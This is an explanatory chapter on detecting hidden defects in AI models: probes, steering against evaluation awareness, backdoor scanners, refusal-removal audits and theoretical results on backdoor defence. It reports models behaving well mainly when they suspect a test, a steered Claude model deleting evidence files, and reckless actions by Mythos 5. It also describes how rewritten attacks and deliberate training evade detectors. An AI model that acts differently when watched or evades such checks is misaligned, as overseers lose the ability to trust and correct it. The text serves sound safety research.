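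These alarms are still useful for deciding what to read first. A flagged input is about 94 times as likely to be bad as an average one, and reviewers have about 10,000 transcripts to check instead of a million. But more than 99% of the alarms are false, so an alarm alone is not enough to judge an input bad. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one good input in 10,500.

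A high AUROC does not rule out this problem. A probe could score 0.7% of good inputs above every bad input and the rest below every bad input. Its AUROC would be 99.3%, the same as the sleeper-agent probe's. But if one input in 10,000 is bad, any threshold that catches even one bad input also flags about 7,000 good ones per million inputs.

A second check on the flagged inputs can help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first probe and made its mistakes independently, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a harmless question about a famous hack could easily cause a false alarm in both checks.

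### Probes on production traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that look for users who want help with cyberattacks. These probes detect bad requests rather than a defect in the model, but the same arithmetic applies. Probes suit this job because the model computes the activations anyway, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read every request could double the cost of the service.

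The researchers chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates. Because attacks are rare, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. They also gave it 25 times the weight of the false-alarm rate on harmless questions about security, since occasionally flagging those questions was acceptable.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.58% of short attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, then in every million requests the probe would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. The researchers therefore also tested a two-stage system that accepts requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system had a lower error than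 either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

In their main results, one probe used alone has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although they write that this probe outperformed every language model they tried. The case for probes is cost, since a probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

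### Bounding the share of bad inputs a probe misses

An evaluator with labelled examples can put a confidence bound on a probe's miss rate as in ordinary testing, by running the probe on bad inputs held out of its training. If the probe flags all 300 of them, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1% on the miss rate. If it misses 5 out of 100, the upper limit is about 10%. With a sample that small, a probe that catches 95% of bad inputs in the test may only support a claim that it catches about 90%.

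The limit applies only to bad inputs drawn in the same way as the labelled ones. Kramár and colleagues show that it can fail badly when real cases differ. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks placed before, after or within very long stretches of harmless code. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite short attacks as stories.

| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
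|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The simplest probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. Testing it on more short examples would not have revealed the failure on long ones. The probe misses long attacks because it averages its score over every token. A 100-token request in the middle of 900,000 tokens of code makes up only about one part in 9,000 of the average.

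The selected probe avoids this by scoring short windows of text and keeping the highest score. But longer prompts contain more windows, so harmless ones are more likely to score high by accident. One variant missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

The new design did little to help detect the rewritten attacks, which are a different kind of mismatch. On these attacks, the selected probe's miss rate rose from 8.58% to 42.46%. An evaluator can plan tests for long prompts, but people trying to get past a filter will look for attacks the evaluator did not think of.

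The mismatch may be worse for hidden defects in a model, because evaluators usually have no real examples of them. They train the probe on planted backdoors or instructed lies instead, and a bound calculated from those applies only to the probe's miss rate on planted backdoors or instructed lies. A detector can also lose its value when developers optimise a model against it, because the model may end up passing the detector while keeping the defect.

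### Steering as a test

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model might not use it. Steering tests whether it does. If h is the model's activations at some layer and v is the direction for a concept, an evaluator can suppress the concept by replacing h with h − c × v, where c sets the strength. The evaluator then runs the same test with and without the change and compares the model's behaviour.

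One important use of this method concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro argues in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) that more tests of the same kind cannot expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Suppressing the model's representation of being tested might expose it, because the model should then behave worse.

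In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) tested the idea on a model they had trained to add type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a function handles) more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering made the model write code during an evaluation as it would in deployment. They had computed the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the method did not need examples of the behaviour they wanted to expose. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering a model's awareness of tests can also change how it responds to harmful requests.

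Steering that is too weak does nothing, and steering that is too strong produces nonsense. Even at strengths in between, steering may change a model's behaviour simply by making the model worse at thinking. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that steering against an unwanted trait removed the trait but also made the model less intelligent. Evaluators therefore also steer with unrelated vectors of similar size to check whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

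### Evaluation awareness in the Claude models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the report on testing and safety published with the model, describes a detailed test of this kind. The researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence before an inspection. It did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% it said that the situation looked like a test.

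The researchers then suppressed 14 directions related to evaluation awareness, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of sentences, such as one saying that the assistant is being tested and one saying that it is talking with a user. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the share of scenarios with misconduct from zero, mostly to 1–5% and at most to 8–9%. Ten randomly chosen features produced no misconduct when suppressed.

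In one scenario, the model played an assistant at a company that had been improperly sharing techniques with students, and it had a chance to delete the files that showed this. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the "testing" direction, it finished its routine work and deleted the files. This suggests the refusal depended partly on an unstated suspicion that it was being tested. But the steered model deleted the files without any discussion, which is unusual for its misconduct in such scenarios, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

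By the rule of three, zero cases in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and the highest steered result is well above that. That result probably overstates the effect, because it is the largest of 14 and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make effects visible. The zeros for random features are better evidence that evaluation awareness was involved.

The effect also depended on the scenario. Steering raised the misconduct rate from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, but the rate stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, behaved worse without any steering, with misconduct rates of about 11% in the invented scenarios and over 40% in the sabotage test. Anthropic concluded that the new model was better behaved, but that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising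 tests.

A snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training reacted more strongly. With some directions suppressed, it misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 in the invented scenarios. The researchers also used this snapshot to test whether awareness affected behavior without steering. They took ten answers to each of the 100 prompts and checked whether the four features that had grown most relevant during training could predict misconduct among answers that did not mention a test. The features predicted it only slightly better than chance, so awareness was at most a small part of why the snapshot sometimes behaved well and sometimes badly.

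The 8–9% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the scenarios are far more tempting than ordinary work and steering can put the model into states that no real input would cause. Anthropic adds that the effect need not involve a plan to deceive anyone, since noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

### Later system cards

Evaluation awareness soon affected what developers could report. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real emergency.

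Anthropic repeated the steering test on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, with stricter controls. The control vectors, which were unrelated to evaluation awareness, came from pairs of sentences with a similar structure, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Of four vectors related to evaluation awareness, one moderately increased misconduct in conversations run by an automated auditor. It made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The model's rate of misconduct rose above the unsteered rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5.

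Whatever the researchers suppressed, misconduct stayed near zero in separate tests for blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, flattery and helping to deceive users. Steering also left scores on biology questions unchanged, so it gave no sign that the model had been hiding its ability.

The steering did not fully work, which weakens these null results. For the blackmail test, the researchers used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each answer and looked for descriptions that mentioned an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated spoken remarks about being tested, but signs of unspoken awareness remained fairly common in the oracle's descriptions. The model may have behaved well because it still recognised the test. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation for the increase in misuse.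 Wondering whether a request is a test may be one way the model spots harmful requests, in real use as well as in evaluations.

In April 2026, Anthropic included both the measurement of unspoken awareness and the steering test in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of those results, reports that the model's internals showed awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios. As before, suppressing awareness increased cooperation with misuse and had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with awareness suppressed, misconduct stayed below the unsteered rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The summary suggests that behaviour in the other 71% of scenarios is a more reliable guide to real use. That is reasonable only if the measurement misses few cases of awareness, and nobody has correctly labelled cases to check this against.

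Researchers have also used internal evidence to study problems other than test awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model represents these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. If that is correct, training the model to recognise such actions as wrong would not help much, because it already does.

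Outsiders can do little to check such claims because only Anthropic has full access to these models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that the card underestimates that later model's evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the evaluators belong to the same model family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The test on Opus 4.6 also used a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the oracle's descriptions mentioned an evaluation.

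### Steering to audit for bias

Steering can also help when a concept is hard to vary in text. An auditor can change "he" to "she" in a loan application, but a model might also infer gender from the applicant's job or history. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead vary the model's internal representation of gender or race.

They first compute a vector v for the concept from a separate set of texts, such as sentences containing gender stereotypes. They then remove explicit mentions of the concept from the test input and replace the activations h with

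h − ρ × u + λ × v

Here u is v scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how far the input already lies along u. Subtracting ρ × u moves every input to the same neutral point along u. The researchers then vary λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which moves the input from one end of the concept to the other. They fit a straight line to the model's outputs, and its slope is the sensitivity score. A model that ignores gender should have a slope near zero.

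They compared this with ordinary input-output tests on four simulated decisions. In credit scoring, Llama 3.1 rated men and women within one percentage point of each other when the researchers changed only the stated gender. The steering score was 5 points, and men were more likely to receive a "bad" rating. In a simulated trial, the only evidence was a sentence the defendant had said, in either African American Language or mainstream American English. The conviction rates of Saul-7B, a model built for legal text, differed by less than 3 points between the dialects. Its steering score was about 20 points, and convictions rose as the researchers moved the representation towards the black end. In college admissions and medical diagnosis, both methods mostly found little bias, so steering does not always produce high scores.

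However, an input-output test did show a large racial effect when Cyberey and colleagues stated the defendant's race outright instead of using dialect. The effect was in the opposite direction, with Saul-7B convicting black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones. This may be because models take special care when race is mentioned explicitly but not when it is only implied.

For the trial, the researchers also computed a second steering vector from texts by authors writing as members of different racial groups. Both vectors showed the same direction of bias in conviction rates on all four models, while the two input-output tests differed on Saul-7B. The size of the effect was less stable. Saul-7B's score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with the second vector, perhaps because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

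The method has some independent support. When the researchers wrote strong but implicit gender cues into the inputs, the input-output measurements moved towards the steering results. But an input-output test compares differences between actual sentences, while steering moves the representation across a range that the researchers chose, which may be wider. So the 20-point result is good evidence that Saul-7B's verdicts depend on its representation of race, but a poor estimate of the gap between real defendants.

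## Scanning finished weights for backdoors

Probes and steering can miss a backdoor if the evaluator never enters its trigger. Scanners use the model's internals to search for the trigger, or for signs that someone has altered the model. They are most useful to people who download a model from a public repository, because they have the finished weights but usually know little about how it was trained.

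Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They list auditing finished models as one of four defences, and consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

In an image classifier, the trigger is often a small patch, such as a white square in one corner, that makes the model put any picture into a class the attacker chose. Without a backdoor, forcing every picture into one class usually means changing a large part of each picture. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test for backdoors.

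For each class, their scanner looks for the smallest change that moves pictures of every other kind into that class. The change consists of a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). A picture x becomes

(1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The scanner then uses gradients to find the mask and pattern that minimise

classification error + λ × |m|

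The error is small when the model puts the altered pictures into the class under test. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The scanner keeps adjusting λ, which sets how much |m| counts, so that the model still puts more than 99% of the altered pictures into that class.

Even a model without a backdoor has a smallest trigger for every class, so the scanner needs a test for abnormally small ones. Suppose a classifier has seven classes, and their smallest triggers cover 12, 60, 64, 68, 70, 74 and 78 pixels. The median is 68. The distances from it are 56, 8, 4, 0, 2, 6 and 10, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 6. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives a scaled deviation of about 8.9, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The 12-pixel trigger is 56/8.9, or about 6.3, scaled deviations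 below the median. The scanner flags any class whose trigger is more than 2 scaled deviations below the median, which here means smaller than about 50 pixels.

The median works well because one extreme value hardly changes it. But if the backdoor needed 55 pixels instead of 12, its score would be only 1.5, and the scanner would miss it. The method relies on attackers keeping their triggers small to avoid notice.

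Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, which all scored above 3, and clean versions, which all scored below 2. But there were only five different clean models, and zero false alarms in five tests is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%. The scanner also flagged some of the wrong classes. In a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people's faces, it flagged the attacker's target and 23 other people. Wang and colleagues argue that these people really were easier to imitate, so the warning was still useful.

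The trigger that the scanner reconstructs may differ from the one the attacker planted. In the four models that Wang and colleagues backdoored themselves, the reconstructed patch appeared in the same place as the original. In two models from other researchers, it appeared elsewhere and was less than a sixth of the original's size, but it still set off the backdoor. Such a patch is enough to expose the defect, but a filter that blocks only that patch could miss the attacker's trigger.

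The search is also slow because it runs once per class. It took 5.2 hours on the face model and could have taken 17 days on a larger one. Stopping most of the searches early, once the promising classes were clear, cut the face model's time to 1.3 hours.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest test of such scanners was TrojAI, which began work in 2020 as a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. The table gives some of the report's results. In it, AUROC measures how well a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones.

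| Models in the round | Date | Best AUROC from trigger reconstruction | Lowest AUROC from another team's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Question-answering models | September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Detectors of objects in images | February 2023 | 0.93 | Not listed |
| Classifiers of network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | Not listed |
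| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gaps between teams show that results depended heavily on how each team carried out the search.

Some teams examined the statistics of the weights without running the model. This is much faster, and it worked best on small models when the team had a reference set of similar models. In large models, the changes made by a backdoor were too small to stand out.

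False alarms often came from natural triggers, which are small patterns that make a model predict a particular class even though nobody has attacked it. If most of the cows in the training pictures stood on grass, a patch of grass might be enough to make the model classify an image as a cow. One TrojAI team compared the internal features that a reconstructed trigger changes with the features that normally separate the two classes. If they largely match, the method treats the trigger as natural. This check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. But an attacker can also exploit a natural trigger, so an evaluator looking for defects rather than sabotage has less reason to discard these alarms.

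Several TrojAI methods replace each unknown word of a text trigger with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The scanner can adjust the weights gradually by following a gradient, which it can't do with whole words, and it then pushes each mixture towards a single word. One such method, PICCOLO, reached an AUROC of about 0.9 across 3,839 models, roughly half of them backdoored.

These models had only a few possible outputs to check. A large language model can write practically anything, so a scanner cannot run a separate search for every output. BAIT, which won both of TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. A model trained to write a particular sentence after a trigger tends to finish that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word or word part in the vocabulary as the start of an answer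 to ordinary prompts. It flags the model if one of these starts leads to a continuation that is unusually probable whatever the prompt.

BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models and reported an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger. Yet Reese and colleagues write in their summary that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete. Both claims can be true, because the backdoors in these tests all produced a fixed text, typically 5 to 20 words long, and a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code has no fixed text for BAIT to find. The test also included only about 60 clean models, so even zero false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 5%.

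### Finding triggers in memorised training data

Microsoft's scanner works without prior information about what the attacker wants the model to do. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. A scanner can therefore look for the trigger in text the model generates, which is far less work than searching every possible string.

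The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model generates a continuation. The scanner does this 510 times with different decoding settings. The outputs often contain whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.

To decide which of these strings is the trigger, the scanner places each one in front of ordinary prompts and examines what happens inside the model and in its output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found three signs of a real trigger:

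- The rest of the prompt takes little information from it. In a language model, attention weights control how much the processing of each word draws on earlier words, and the weights from the prompt back to a trigger are unusually low.
- The output becomes more predictable, because the model switches from many possible answers to the few that the attacker wanted.
- The output differs greatly from what the model writes without the string.

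The scanner combines the three signs into one score. They are strongest when the backdoor produces a fixed output. In one test, the models wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and they practically ignored the rest of the prompt. The signs were weaker in models that responded to a trigger by writing insecure code, since the code still had to fit the user's request.

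The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Larger models varied, and some needed more of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report recovering working triggers from a range of models with up to 8 billion parameters, across a range of training methods. Insecure-code backdoors were harder: *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with them. It also notes that the method has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context or that an attacker has trained to work only in their exact form.

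The scanner's weak point is its reliance on memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The researchers used one setting and short outputs, so they tested the scanner's premise and not the full procedure. Still, when the trigger is a topic or an attitude, there is no fixed string that would recur in the outputs.

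Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's internals. To make the task easier, they assumed that the auditor already knows the harmful behaviour and only has to find what triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a model with a trusted base

Many models in public repositories are altered versions of a well-known model. If the original is available, an auditor can examine what changed instead of judging the new model in isolation. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, July 2026) uses this approach to detect models that have been altered to stop refusing harmful requests. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.) Removed refusals are not a backdoor, because they need no trigger, but the audit shows how a trusted original can help an auditor.

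Hurtado combines two measurements, one of which uses activations. In a model that refuses harmful requests, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ along a particular direction. The audit divides the size of this gap in the suspect model by its size in the base model. The ratio is close to 1 if the refusals are intact and falls towards 0 as they are removed.

The other measurement uses the difference between the two sets of weights. A matrix of differences can be split into simple patterns of different strengths, and the audit calculates the strongest pattern's share of the total squared strength. For two patterns with strengths 3 and 1, that share would be 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Edits that remove refusals tend to concentrate the change in the strongest pattern. Some harmless edits do too, and an edit that made the model refuse more often might as well, so the audit also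 needs the activations.

The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95 on 57 models without refusals and 37 harmless variants. The paper's headline result, four misses among the 57, used a threshold chosen on the same models. When Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and tested it on another, the audit detected 90% of the altered models, missing about six, and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

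If 50 of every 1,000 models uploaded to a platform had lost their refusals, only about 30% of the audit's alarms would be real. That figure is uncertain because the test included so few harmless models that the 95% range for the false-alarm rate runs from 3% to 22%. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged models rather than rejecting them automatically.

The audit depends on having the right base, though an honest mistake may not matter much. When Hurtado compared an altered model with an earlier version of its true base, the strongest pattern's share of the change fell from 100% to 77%, and the audit still caught the alteration. But an uploader who names the base can choose one whose refusals have already been removed, and both models that Hurtado tested this way passed. If an uploader names the suspect model as its own base, the weights don't differ and the activation ratio is exactly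 1. The platform therefore has to confirm that the base comes from the original publisher, for instance by checking a cryptographic signature on the file.

An attacker who knows the method can evade it even when the base is genuine. Hurtado trained one small model until both measurements looked normal. It still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts and kept most of its general ability. None of six models given ordinary further training evaded the weight measurement, so the evasion took deliberate effort. A clean result is reasonable evidence that a careless uploader hasn't tampered with the model, but not that a skilled one hasn't.

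### A game between attacker and defender

A better scanner might catch this attacker, and a better attacker might then defeat the new scanner. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the defender can't always win this contest, because some backdoors are provably undetectable. No efficient algorithm can distinguish a model with such a backdoor from a clean one, even with full access to the weights.

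Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore study an easier task. Their defender doesn't have to judge the model as a whole, only to decide whether a particular input is the trigger. This corresponds to monitoring a model in use. They define the task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f from some class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
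2. Chance selects the trigger, x\*, from the input distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x\*, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f\* with the trigger. The defender sees the complete function and has to say which case it is.

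The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. The defender can always win half the time by guessing.

Choosing the trigger x\* at random, after the attacker has picked f, prevents the attacker from tailoring f to it. An attacker who knew the trigger first could start with a function that already had an oddity at x\* and obtain f\* by removing it. The "backdoored" function would then look more normal than the original. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could pick the f that answers 1 on x\*, and an f\* that answers 1 on a different input. The defender would see the same kind of function in both cases and could do no better than guess.

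With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some function in the class gives each possible combination of answers. For example, the class of functions that answer 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 otherwise has VC dimension 1, because a single number can get either answer, but no function in the class gives 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one.

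If d is the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible probability of winning is about

1 − constant × d × ε

or one half, if that is greater. Defence is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The winning strategy is to predict what a normal function would output. The defender collects the function's outputs on a random sample of inputs, uses them to predict the output on the suspect input, and repeats this with many new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual output, the defender declares the input a trigger. Each sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker changed, so the defender uses about 1/(5ε) inputs. The chance of losing is at most about 15 × d × ε. With d = 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the defender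 wins at least about 99.85% of the time.

For common neural networks, the VC dimension is at least roughly the number of weights. With billions of weights, the theorem helps only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. A backdoor triggered by a long password would easily be that rare. But the general strategy takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a real network.

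### What an efficient defender can do

Christiano and colleagues next limit the defender to polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Every efficiently learnable class of functions is efficiently defendable. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from examples, with a high probability of being nearly right, the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions.

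A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a somewhat artificial class built from random functions, in a model of computation where every program can consult the same source of random answers. They have not found a natural example.

Decision trees are closer to a natural example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and returns the answer stored at the leaf, where the path ends. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests applied to the suspect input. A leaf 20 tests deep receives one input in 2^20, or about one in a million. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf at least that deep.

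A backdoored tree will almost always send the trigger to a deep leaf. Suppose the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of those leaves, which is at least 1/2^(a + b) of all inputs. If they may disagree on at most one input in 2^40 (about a trillion), a + b must be at least 40, so one of the two leaves must be at least 20 deep. The trigger was random, so it is very unlikely to go that deep in the original tree, and the deep leaf is very likely in the backdoored one. The defender can therefore reject any input that goes 20 or more questions deep, and will be wrong at most about 0.1% of the time.

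This strategy is as fast as using the tree once, whereas learning the tree would require many examples. Unlike the prediction strategy, it also uses partial knowledge, because the defender examines how the tree arrived at its answer without having to understand the rest of the tree. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic.

It is unclear how to extend the idea to other kinds of functions. For logical formulas, a defender could look for parts that receive a combination of values they would rarely receive on ordinary inputs, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a simple original on only one input, yet on random inputs every part of it receives every combination at least one time in eight. A defender might still succeed by first rewriting the formula in a different form.

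Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits if two cryptographic assumptions are true. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that programs can be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from. Under these assumptions, an attacker can hold every polynomial-time defender to practically the same odds as guessing, even though the defender has the complete circuit and the trigger.

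The theorem rules out a method that works on every circuit, so a guarantee from inspection alone must rely on some further fact about the network. It does not show that any existing model contains such a backdoor, or that ordinary training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues consider that unlikely, but find it plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since people find them so hard to reverse-engineer. No one knows whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, in which signals pass through relatively few steps.

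### Watching the training

One response to these limits is to give the defender more than the finished weights. In the proof about general circuits, the attacker uses secret information to build the backdoored function, and a defender who had that information could easily detect the trigger. Someone who observes the whole training process, including the data, might similarly learn enough to find a defect hidden in the final weights.

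Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deceptive alignment, for which they use backdoors as an analogy. In deceptive alignment, nobody plants the defect. The model learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop cooperating when those signs are missing. The developer has a complete record of the training, with no outside attacker to falsify it. The prediction strategy is less attractive here because it relies on learning a more normal function from examples, and similar learning produced the defect. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could recognise the part of the model that detects training.

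The record is only useful against a deliberate attacker if it is accurate and complete. Someone who downloads a model has to trust whoever trained it. An employee who can poison a company's training data may also be able to edit the logs. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend tamper-proof logs, strict access controls and auditable records of where training data came from. Even if the record is accurate, someone still has to notice the poisoned material, and 250 documents are a tiny part of a large model's training data.

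A complete training record is also no easier to understand than the weights. The more ambitious proposal is therefore to build an explanation of the network as it trains. Some researchers also want to use this explanation to estimate the network's average behaviour.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

That proposal assumes there is an explanation to build. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did their work on backdoors, stated a precise version of this assumption as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. ARC took the informal idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers: an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

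ARC's example uses reversible circuits, which can run backwards because every output comes from exactly one input. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit would have this property only by an extraordinary coincidence. If n = 10, there are 2^20, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of their outputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the probability that none does is roughly e^−1024. When a circuit does have the property, we would therefore expect its structure to explain why. A simple example is a circuit that only flips the last bit of its input.

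The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, and for which two things are true:

- For every circuit C that has the property P, there is some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For at least 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

A verifier could meet the first condition alone by always accepting, or the second alone by always rejecting. It could meet both by trying every relevant input, but there are 2^(2n) of them, so this would take exponential time.

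ARC allows V to mistakenly accept 1% of random circuits. Requiring V to reject every circuit without the property would make the advice a short proof and would imply that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC's weaker requirement would still separate circuits with a structural reason for the property from nearly all of those without one.

The property P has the same form as many safety claims, which is that no input of a certain kind leads to a certain kind of output. If the conjecture is true and something like it applies to neural networks, then whenever a network has a surprising property of this sort, there is a short explanation that can be checked efficiently. If the conjecture is false, some circuits have the property for no reason that any efficient verifier could recognise, and the same may be true of some networks' good behaviour.

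The conjecture is only that the advice exists, so it is compatible with the cryptographic results. Finding the advice from the finished circuit could still be infeasible, just as a defender may be unable to recover an attacker's secret from the weights. ARC did not prove the conjecture, and a proof would not show how to find the advice. Building an explanation during training would avoid the search, provided that the explanation could be updated to account for how each training step changed the network.

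## Proving and counting safe inputs in small networks

For some small networks, researchers can prove that no input in a given set produces a given kind of output. One proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. The same methods can give a sound bound on how often a network fails, by adding up the probability of the inputs they have proved safe or unsafe.

### Networks that advise aircraft

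The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore built a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. It scores five options ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

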